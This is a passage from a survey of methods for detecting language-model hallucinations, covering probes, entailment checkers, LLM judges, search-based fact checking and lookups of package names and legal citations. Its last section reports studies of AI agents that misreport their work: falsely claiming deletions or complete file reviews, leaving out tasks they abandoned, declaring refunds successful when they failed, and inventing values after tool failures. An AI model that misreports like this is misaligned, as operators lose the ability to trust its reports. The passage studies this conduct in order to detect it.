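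These labels contain errors. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the team planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as hallucinated. The same procedure labelled the test data, so some of the probe's apparent false alarms may be real errors, and some of its apparent correct detections may be false alarms.

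Token labels can mark correct tokens as hallucinated. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, every token in the phrase gets the label "hallucinated", though the mistake is in the last digits. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, therefore has two parts. One compares each token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. The other uses only the highest score within each entity, called the span maximum. This second part is small when at least one token in each hallucinated entity scores high and every token in each supported entity scores low. Training starts with the token-by-token part and gradually shifts to the span maximum.

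A stronger variant adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights, to the layers before the probe and trains them together with it. The adapters make errors easier to detect but also change what the model writes. Without a penalty for this, an adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons against the original model on general requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising the adapters for changing the model's token probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8% and the MMLU score to 71.2%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.89.

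The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact requires long answers on general topics, HealthBench requires long answers on medical topics, TriviaQA requires short answers, and MATH consists of mathematics problems. All figures are AUROC except those in the second column, which are recall on LongFact at a 10% false positive rate.

| Method | LongFact | Recall, LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
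|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Some of the gap on long answers may come from how the researchers adapted semantic entropy. They sampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity, and a continuation can move on to a different fact even when the original is correct. The TriviaQA scores overstate how well every method works, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.86 on MATH is more surprising, since the probes had no mathematics in their training. The solutions also contain no entities to check, so the researchers used the highest token score in each one. The result suggests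 that the probe detects something more general than invented names.

Asking the model directly whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination didn't recover the same information. The model's replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones, and fine-tuning the model for this task barely helped.

Long training examples are expensive to label but seem to be necessary. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

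### Stopping an answer part-way

Because the probe scores tokens as they appear, a system can interrupt the model before it finishes a wrong answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and replaced the answer with "I don't know".

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of questions, down from 76.1%, and the share of attempts that were right rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, a drop of roughly five in six, while right answers fell from about 212 to 96, a drop of more than half. The researchers say that any meaningful cut in hallucinations currently loses about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical where users expect help as well as accuracy. SimpleQA is hard for this model, however,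 and on questions it mostly gets right there would be fewer errors to remove and more correct answers to lose.

The probes can also miss false relations between real things. For example, the claim that opposition from Henry Jackson, a real US senator, stopped the Senate from ratifying a certain treaty could be false even though it contains no invented name. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes were trained on some of these errors, but the study doesn't report a separate detection rate for them. The study also didn't target answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

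### Probes for closed models

Only the company that serves a closed model can attach a probe to it, but customers may be able to use a second model instead. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on one open model, ran another model's finished answers through that model, and scored them with the probe. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probe achieved on its own model's answers. Larger models worked better as detectors, and answers from smaller models were easier to check. The researchers suggest that a small detector model may lack the knowledge to recognise some true statements by a larger one. An operator who checks a flagship model with a small open one will therefore probably see more mistakes than these averages imply. The method also requires running all the text through a second model.

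*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states of a separate observer model to check whether an answer is supported by the documents the answering model received. The answers came from several models, two of them closed. The main score was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when averaged task by task. Pooling raises the score because some tasks produce more hallucinations than others, so a detector can score higher by recognising the task. Each probe works with only one observer model, so an operator who replaces the observer has to extract hidden states again and train a new probe. Extraction takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

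### How complicated a probe needs to be

A linear probe on one layer ignores most of the activations. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, October 2026) uses activations from nine layers and every token of the answer. This much data is hard to work with because each token has thousands of numbers in every layer and answers vary in length.

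Their method, LOTUS, first removes the token dimension. For each position in the hidden state, it records the highest value across the answer, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. This gives three tables X of fixed size, with layers as rows and hidden-state features as columns. LOTUS then compresses each table:

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

U_L contains a few typical patterns across layers, U_F contains 64 patterns across features, and G records how strongly each pairing of a layer pattern with a feature pattern appears in the answer. The method learns both sets of patterns from unlabelled answers, choosing those that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then turns the 896 numbers in the three compressed tables into a score, and this is the only step that needs labels.

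LOTUS had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92 across two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four question sets, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. LOTUS beat ACT-ViT, a larger neural network that also uses activations from many layers, in six of the eight combinations of model and question set. ACT-ViT did better on TriviaQA, the largest question set, where it had to store three to four times as much data.

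Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the detectors identify wrong answers or only hard questions. An ordinary AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a detector can score well by picking out the questions the model tends to get wrong. The researchers therefore computed a second AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. Semantic entropy always gets 0.50 on this measure because it gives every answer to a question the same score. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, HARP, an earlier trained detector, fell from 0.78 to 0.68 on the Qwen model. LOTUS fell from 0.88 to 0.82, so most of its success came from the answers themselves. Identifying hard questions is still useful for deciding when to decline, but it doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

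None of the eight methods they compared with LOTUS was a plain linear probe, so it isn't clear how much the extra complexity helps. When the researchers kept only the highest values and dropped the other summaries, AUROC changed by less than one point in every combination. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough. It reports that the difference between hidden states for right and wrong outputs is overwhelmingly in their average position, which a linear probe can detect, and that more complex detectors did worse than a logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports some benefit from adding trainable vectors to the model's input before applying a linear probe. This improved detection on trivia, arithmetic and medical questions when the test questions came from the same set as the training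 questions.

### New subjects and languages

Probe performance varies far more across new material than across these designs. The mean-shift paper found a direction in the activations that separated prepared pairs of correct and hallucinated examples with an AUROC of 0.943. The same direction scored 0.477 on text the model had generated itself, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that worked on generated text was almost at right angles to the first. A probe trained on ready-made true and false statements may therefore be useless on a model's live answers.

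How well a detector works also depends on the subject. Earlier research had identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors based on such neurons on each of six subjects and tested each detector on all six, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on the others. Detectors trained on code averaged only 0.585 even when tested on code.

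Part of this drop probably comes from the tasks rather than the subjects. The finance task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence, the code task was to spot security flaws, and another was to make moral judgements, so wrong answers on these tasks aren't invented facts. The choice of neurons was also rather unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector with a different random seed, an average of 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both.

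The probes by Obeso's group held up much better on HealthBench, which was not in their training data. Their training prompts did include medical topics, however, so HealthBench tested them on new prompts but not on an entirely new field. The safest conclusion from all these results is that an operator needs labelled examples from its own field, written by the model it uses or a very similar one.

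Similarly, the trained detectors that Datta and colleagues tested worked well outside English only if their training included the language in which they were used. When trained on English alone, a detector based on the model's attention scores lost about a fifth of its AUROC on German questions about capitals and about a third on Urdu ones, which left the Urdu result close to chance. Training on all five languages together recovered nearly all of the loss. In Urdu, for example, the detector then had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one trained on Urdu alone.

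### Out-of-distribution detection

An older method from image classification needs no examples of errors. It assumes that a classifier works well on images like those in its training data and badly on others, and it measures how far each new image's activations lie from the training images' activations. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for the new image, μ is the average for training images of a class, and Σ describes how those images vary around μ. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training images hardly vary. If the image is far from every class, the detector flags it as out of distribution.

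Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting wrong outputs. A classifier may correctly recognise a cat in a photo much brighter than any in its training data, and it may mistake a ship for a plane in an ordinary photo. The researchers call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope. The scope depends on the particular model, whereas what counts as unfamiliar depends only on the task and the training data. An image of something outside the classifier's categories, such as a frog shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", is both unfamiliar and out of scope.

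One of their examples shows how much detecting unfamiliar images can differ from detecting errors. A classifier labels 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% of the same images after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a detector separates 1,000 ordinary images from 1,000 brightened ones without mistakes. It flags all the brightened images, including 804 that the classifier got right. It also passes 63 ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. Its precision in detecting the classifier's errors is therefore 20%, and its recall is 76%.

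Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They found that very good results at spotting such images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by these results doesn't identify the best one for catching the classifier's errors. They recommend testing detectors on the classifier's actual mistakes and removing images it gets wrong from the data that define what is normal. Removing those images improved the detectors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies run-time monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, also treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

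Language models make the method harder to use. Their training data are often secret and always enormous, so an operator can't compute the average activations, and they choose among many thousands of tokens instead of a few classes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two image methods by treating each new token as a classification. The more successful one asks how far the last hidden state z would have to move before a different token came out on top. For the top token a and an alternative c, that distance is approximately

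D = |(w_a − w_c) · z + (b_a − b_c)| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

where w and b are the weights and constants that the model uses to score each token. The detector averages this distance over the likeliest alternatives, adjusts for the size of the hidden state, and averages again over the whole answer. A small result means that the model was often close to writing something else. In place of the missing training average, the researchers use the point at which the model favours no token over any other. They can calculate this from the model's weights alone.

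On three sets of reasoning problems and two small models, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78. Semantic entropy achieved 0.59 to 0.70, though with only three samples per question instead of the usual ten. The method needs no labels or repeated answers, and it added less than one millisecond to the model's 32 milliseconds per token. Its advantage can shrink on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

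In the Llama model that Liu and colleagues used, the substitute for the training average is zero, so this version of the score no longer compares the input with any training data. It depends instead on how close the model came to choosing a different token at each step, much like the uncertainty scores based on token probabilities. It is therefore probably also poor at detecting wrong answers that the model gives with confidence.

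## Checking answers against documents and search results

A document that contradicts an answer is evidence of an error however sure the model was.

Sometimes the operator already has material to check the answer against. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection such as a company's manuals and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Other systems let the model call tools that return data. A checker then only has to decide whether the answer follows from the passages or data, which is a test of groundedness. If the model answered from memory, the checker must first find evidence, usually on the web. Checking against this evidence comes closer to testing factuality, but the process is slower and costs more.

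### Entailment models and token detectors

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To check an answer, the operator uses the document as the premise and each claim in the answer as a hypothesis. For example, a shop policy that gives customers 30 days to return goods entails "you can return this after a week", contradicts "you have 60 days" and is neutral on who pays the postage.

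Comparing every claim with every full document is expensive, so checkers first pick out the passages likely to be relevant. The system in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences and selects up to five for each claim. It accepts a claim if an entailment model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports it, and sends all other claims to a larger, more expensive language model. This saves money, but the larger model never checks the claims that the entailment model wrongly accepts. A commercial product described in *Deepchecks* (2026) also finds passages for each statement, scores the entailment, and combines the scores into one for the whole answer. How the product calculates the combined score matters, because an average can hide one false statement among twenty true ones.

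Token detectors check an answer without first splitting it into claims. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds one on ModernBERT, a network that reads text in both directions instead of generating it. The larger version has 396 million parameters. The detector takes the documents, question and answer as one sequence and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It marks neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 as a single span.

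The training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. One answer contains the phrase "the highest 75%", but according to its source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. A check for matching words would miss this error because "highest" and "75%" both appear in the source.

On RAGTruth's test answers, the larger version of the detector reached an F1 of 79% at deciding whether an answer contained anything unsupported. Its F1 was 89% on business reviews written from structured data, 70% on answers to questions, and 60% on news summaries. Its F1 for locating the unsupported words was only 59%, and in summaries it found just 35% of the text that people had marked as unsupported. It is fast, handling 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters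 reached an F1 of 84% on whole answers.

LettuceDetect now supports seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic, using a language model to write the errors in the training data. Operators who can run larger models have several other specialised checkers available. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Lynx, which comes with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which answers yes or no and can also give its reasoning.

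### HaluGate

HaluGate runs a token detector, then an entailment model. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, released it in December 2025. All the figures for its speed and accuracy come from its developers.

A small classifier first reads the user's request and decides whether the answer will need a factual check, as it would for "When was Einstein born?" but not for a request for a poem. The classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and was 96.4% accurate on validation data. According to vLLM, about 35% of requests in live use need no check, and skipping the check for these makes the system 72.2% more efficient, which is a bigger gain than skipping 35% of equally long checks could give.

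If the request needs a check and a tool has returned data, a token detector modelled on LettuceDetect marks the parts of the answer that the data don't support. Its threshold is 0.8. An entailment model then compares each marked span with the data. It labels a contradiction as a severe error and a neutral result as an unverifiable claim. If the data entail the span, it removes the mark.

In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A lookup tool returns the dates 1887–1889, a height of 330 metres and the location, Paris. The model answers that the tower was built in 1950, is 500 metres tall and is in Paris. The classifier sends the answer for checking because the user asked for a fact. The token detector marks "1950" and "500 meters" but not "Paris", and the entailment model finds that both marked spans contradict the tool's data. If the answer had also said, correctly,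 that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, the right verdict on that claim would have been neutral, because the tool's data don't mention the builder.

The whole check adds a median of 76 milliseconds, and 99% of checks finish within 162 milliseconds. According to vLLM, a model typically takes 5 to 30 seconds to write an answer. Long documents take longer to check, and the token detector alone needs about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 milliseconds for 16,000.

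HaluGate's token detector is not very accurate on its own, with an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment model can remove false alarms, but it only checks spans the detector has flagged, so it can't catch hallucinations the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete pipeline. If no tool was called, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and can only label it as unverified.

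### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the whole check in one step. The operator gives it the documents, the question and the answer, and asks whether the documents support everything in the answer. A model used this way is called a judge. The vLLM project estimates that GPT-4 as a judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request, though it quotes those figures to promote its own alternative.

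In an independent comparison, a judge did about as well as more elaborate detectors, but none did very well. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers from three models, each based on supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. Up to six people labelled each sentence. The detectors included SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, but not LettuceDetect or HaluGate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with a carefully written prompt, had the best F1, 0.69, with 82% recall and 60% precision. It agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time even after two rounds of training, so the researchers combined several votes.

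Chen and colleagues chose questions likely to produce errors, so 35% of the answers were wrong by their standard. The judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 29% of the correct answers. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the judge still flagged the same shares of wrong and correct answers, about one in eight flagged answers would be wrong.

The same comparison shows that a detector's score can depend heavily on the source of the errors. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.996 on errors that a language model had been told to write, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models had made without being told to. A very high score from a vendor may therefore only mean that the test errors were artificial. Both detectors also did worse on longer documents. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000, and the judge's fell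 from 0.71 to 0.62.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with at most 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including a judge and a check against retrieved text, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The result may not apply to larger models, but an operator can test for the problem with a small batch of labelled answers.

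### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge is most useful if it knows things that the first model got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models share their mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

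Models from the same company, or built on the same base, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Upgrading both the model and its judge may therefore leave fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the judge also makes.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. Suppose a model gets 100 such questions wrong, and the judge also gets 50 of them wrong. If their wrong choices were independent, the judge would accept about 17 of the 100 errors. If they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, it would accept 30. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

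These judges had no documents to consult, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a judge that has the relevant document. They still suggest that a second opinion from another company's model is less independent than it looks. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models at scoring work against set criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains.

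### Searching for evidence

Search gives a judge evidence that neither model had to remember. The usual procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each of them against a trusted source, in their case Wikipedia. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

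Min and colleagues checked individual facts rather than whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A ChatGPT biography averaged 7.9 sentences and 34.7 facts, and having people check one cost $4. The researchers therefore automated the checking by retrieving Wikipedia passages for each fact and having a language model judge whether they supported it. Their automated estimates of a model's average share of supported facts were off by less than 2%.

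A checker can get the average right while misjudging individual facts, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but run-time detection depends on the individual verdicts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people check 786 facts from biographies with full access to the internet, and FActScore agreed with their majority verdict on only 70%. Often the evidence was on a Wikipedia page other than the subject's. For example, an actor's page may not name the director of a film he appeared in, but the film's own page does. Splitting a biography into individual facts can also remove context that a checker needs, such as which film is meant in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford."

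SAFE, a method from 2024, rewrites each fact in a response so that it makes sense on its own, checks that it is relevant, and then runs five Google searches before giving a verdict. At that rate, a ChatGPT biography of average length would need more than 170 searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with people 84% of the time, and that it cost $0.49 and took 28.7 minutes per response when its steps ran one at a time. Their method, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with people 89% of the time, cost $0.07 and took 7.2 minutes per response.

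Another way to save time is to combine the steps. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this for VeriScore, a pipeline that checks only verifiable claims. For an average response of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge them, which takes about 100 seconds in total. VeriFastScore searches for each sentence instead, then gives the response and all the results to one fine-tuned model that lists and judges the claims in a single pass. It is 6.6 times faster, which would cut the time to about 15 seconds. Its overall scores correlate well with VeriScore's (0.80), but it gave the same verdict on only 66% of individual claims, gave a different one on about 18%, and left out 15%.

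Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, try to make the splitting step more efficient. They found that splitting can distort claims or strip out context. Their method checks simple sentences whole. In complicated sentences, it judges each link between two named things separately and searches again only for links that remain unresolved. The table shows their comparison, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The calls and searches are averages for responses of about 465 words, and the SAFE row counts one search per claim instead of the default five. Coverage is the share of checkable sentences that received a verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a method passes and the share of unsupported ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

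| Method | Model calls | Searches | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

FastFact needs few searches because it relies heavily on what its model already knows, which brings back the risk of shared errors. SAFE's 53.5% is well below the 84% agreement that Zhao's group found, but the two figures come from different texts and models and measure different things. When most claims are true, a checker can agree with people most of the time and still miss most of the errors. Without its second search, ElementCheck was right on 79% of sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. The second search raised this recall to 52% but doubled the false positive rate from 5.5% to 11%.

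Wang and colleagues found that more evidence didn't help by itself. When they skipped the second search but doubled the number of search results, recall fell from 16% to 11%, and with passages from full web pages it fell to 9%. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with a judge that reads full text and decides when it has read enough. Its agreement with people on content was 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between two people. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote, or mistake a vague snippet for confirmation. Fan's group used a newer reasoning model and had citations to follow, and either could explain why the extra text helped.

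### Missing, misused and mistaken sources

"Unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that the checker found no evidence at all. In a RAG system, the search program may have failed to retrieve the right passage, in which case a true claim from the model's memory gets the same flag as an invented one. HaluGate separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones, which at least helps reviewers see which flags are more serious.

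Citations make the evidence easier to find, but someone still has to read it, because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the papers cited in a scientific manuscript support its claims. The tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly to fetch the cited papers. That is practical for a report that someone will read the next day, but too slow for a live chat.

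A source can also be wrong. Min and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards". Wikipedia contained that phrase, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one such award, and the news article cited for the phrase didn't support it. The answer was grounded in a source but false, so a detector would have passed it if given only the sentence containing the phrase and flagged it if given only the table.

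## Checking outputs with rules, code and formal proof

A program can check some outputs without using another model. The result is the same every time and doesn't depend on how fluent or plausible the output is. Simple checks test only the form of an output, while the strongest prove that an answer follows from written rules.

### Format, range and restricted output

Software that reads invoices with a language model can require the total to be a number, the date to exist and the currency to come from a list. Range checks can also flag a negative total or a date three years from now, either of which is almost certainly a mistake. These checks take almost no compute, but they accept a total of $1,450 when the correct total is $1,540.

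An operator can also prevent malformed output instead of rejecting it. In constrained decoding, software works out before each token which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The permitted outputs may be a short list of labels or anything that fits a grammar, such as the rules for a valid data file.

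Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into "billing", "delivery" and "returns", and someone complains about a rude shop assistant. Without restrictions, the model might put 50% of its probability on an invented label, "staff", 30% on "billing", 15% on "delivery" and 5% on "returns". Restricting the output to the three permitted labels raises their probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%. All three are wrong, but the model has to pick one, and the operator no longer sees the invented label that would have revealed the problem. Adding "none of these" to the list helps, as does recording how much probability the restriction removed.

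*PackMonitor* (2026) applies this restriction to software packages, so a model writing code can only name packages that exist. The package may still be the wrong one for the job.

### Looking up names and references

A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package, so an attacker can register malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

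In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent package names. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the code, asked each model which packages its code and the task required, and checked the names against package registries' lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

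The researchers reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. Of those names, 43% came back every time and 39% never did. Many of the errors are therefore consistent, but a lookup can still catch them.

Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a second model's agreement would not show that a package exists. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used real users' prompts, counted each name once, and found that 47 of the 403 Python modules that five newer models named did not exist.

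A lookup can also raise false alarms. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used old package lists and treated the names in Python's import statements as package names. The two often differ. For example, a program that says "import yaml" needs a package called PyYAML. When Churilov corrected for such cases and checked the live registries, the count of invented names from Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the names removed, 189 were import names and 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them. Counting modules that come with Python itself as missing packages also causes false alarms. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a test of small open models, this error raised the apparent hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

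A package can exist and still be unsafe. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. A check that only looks up whether a package exists will accept such a name as soon as it is registered. A company can do better by checking names against its own list of approved packages.

The same method works for anything listed in a register, including research papers, bank accounts and court cases. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, lets software compare legal citations with more than 18 million in its collection. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that this can detect citations to cases that do not exist, but not whether a real case supports the point for which a brief cites it. Finding out whether a later court overturned the case takes a citator, a service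 that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can confirm that an authority exists, but a missing entry is only a reason to investigate, since no collection is complete.

Many filers evidently don't even look up the cases they cite. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks says more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The total excludes fakes that no court noticed.

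The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but some of it may be due to delays in adding cases. The database grew by 936 cases between early May and late November but lists only 928 since the start of April, so some of the additions must be older cases. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

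### Running code and checking actions

Running code in an isolated environment shows whether it works at all, and tests show whether it gives the expected results for particular inputs. Both can miss a fault that appears only with other inputs. Calculations are easier to check. If a model gives $44 as the 17.5% tax on $240, a program can recompute the tax and get $42. Recomputing won't reveal that the rate itself was wrong, for example if it should have been 20%.

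An operator can check an agent's final report of what it did against the log. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account and deleted nothing, yet reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, though its call to the email tool included no attachment.

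Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied such reports on a larger scale. They gave twelve models jobs that required reading a set of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. The files contained planted defects and all fit within the models' context windows. A program used the tool records to work out which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

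Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. In runs where agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file. Agents opened more files when required to delegate work to subagents, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

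These rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. A program measured what the agents had read, but the study relied on the judgement of a model, Claude Opus 4.8, to determine what their reports claimed. An operator can avoid relying on a model for this by having the agent return a plain list of the files it reviewed, which a program can compare with the log.

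Customer service agents make similar claims about refunds and bookings. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 5,826 simulated conversations with airline and retail agents. In about 10% of them, the agent reported success although the database showed otherwise. These made up nearly half of the conversations in which the agent failed. In a third setting, telecoms, this happened in only 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated telecoms customer could check the result independently, but one setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

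Asking a language model to read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had completed the task. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

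The benchmark could compare the final database with a known correct result. A real airline doesn't have one, but it can still check whether the agent did what it reported. If an agent says it has refunded $686 for a booking, the payment system should contain a refund of that amount for that booking. This check catches a refund that never happened, but not one that the agent should not have made.

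Comparing each statement with the record doesn't reveal what the agent left out. In another case from *AgentDecept*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions that a Spotify user had requested, abandoned the removals and reported only the additions. Every action in its report had taken place. A complete check therefore compares each part of the user's request with the record.

Agents also invent results when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), they stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut these fabrications about tenfold. It also gave agents a fixed marker that a text search can find. If the log contains an error and the answer lacks the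 marker, the operator has reason to check the answer.

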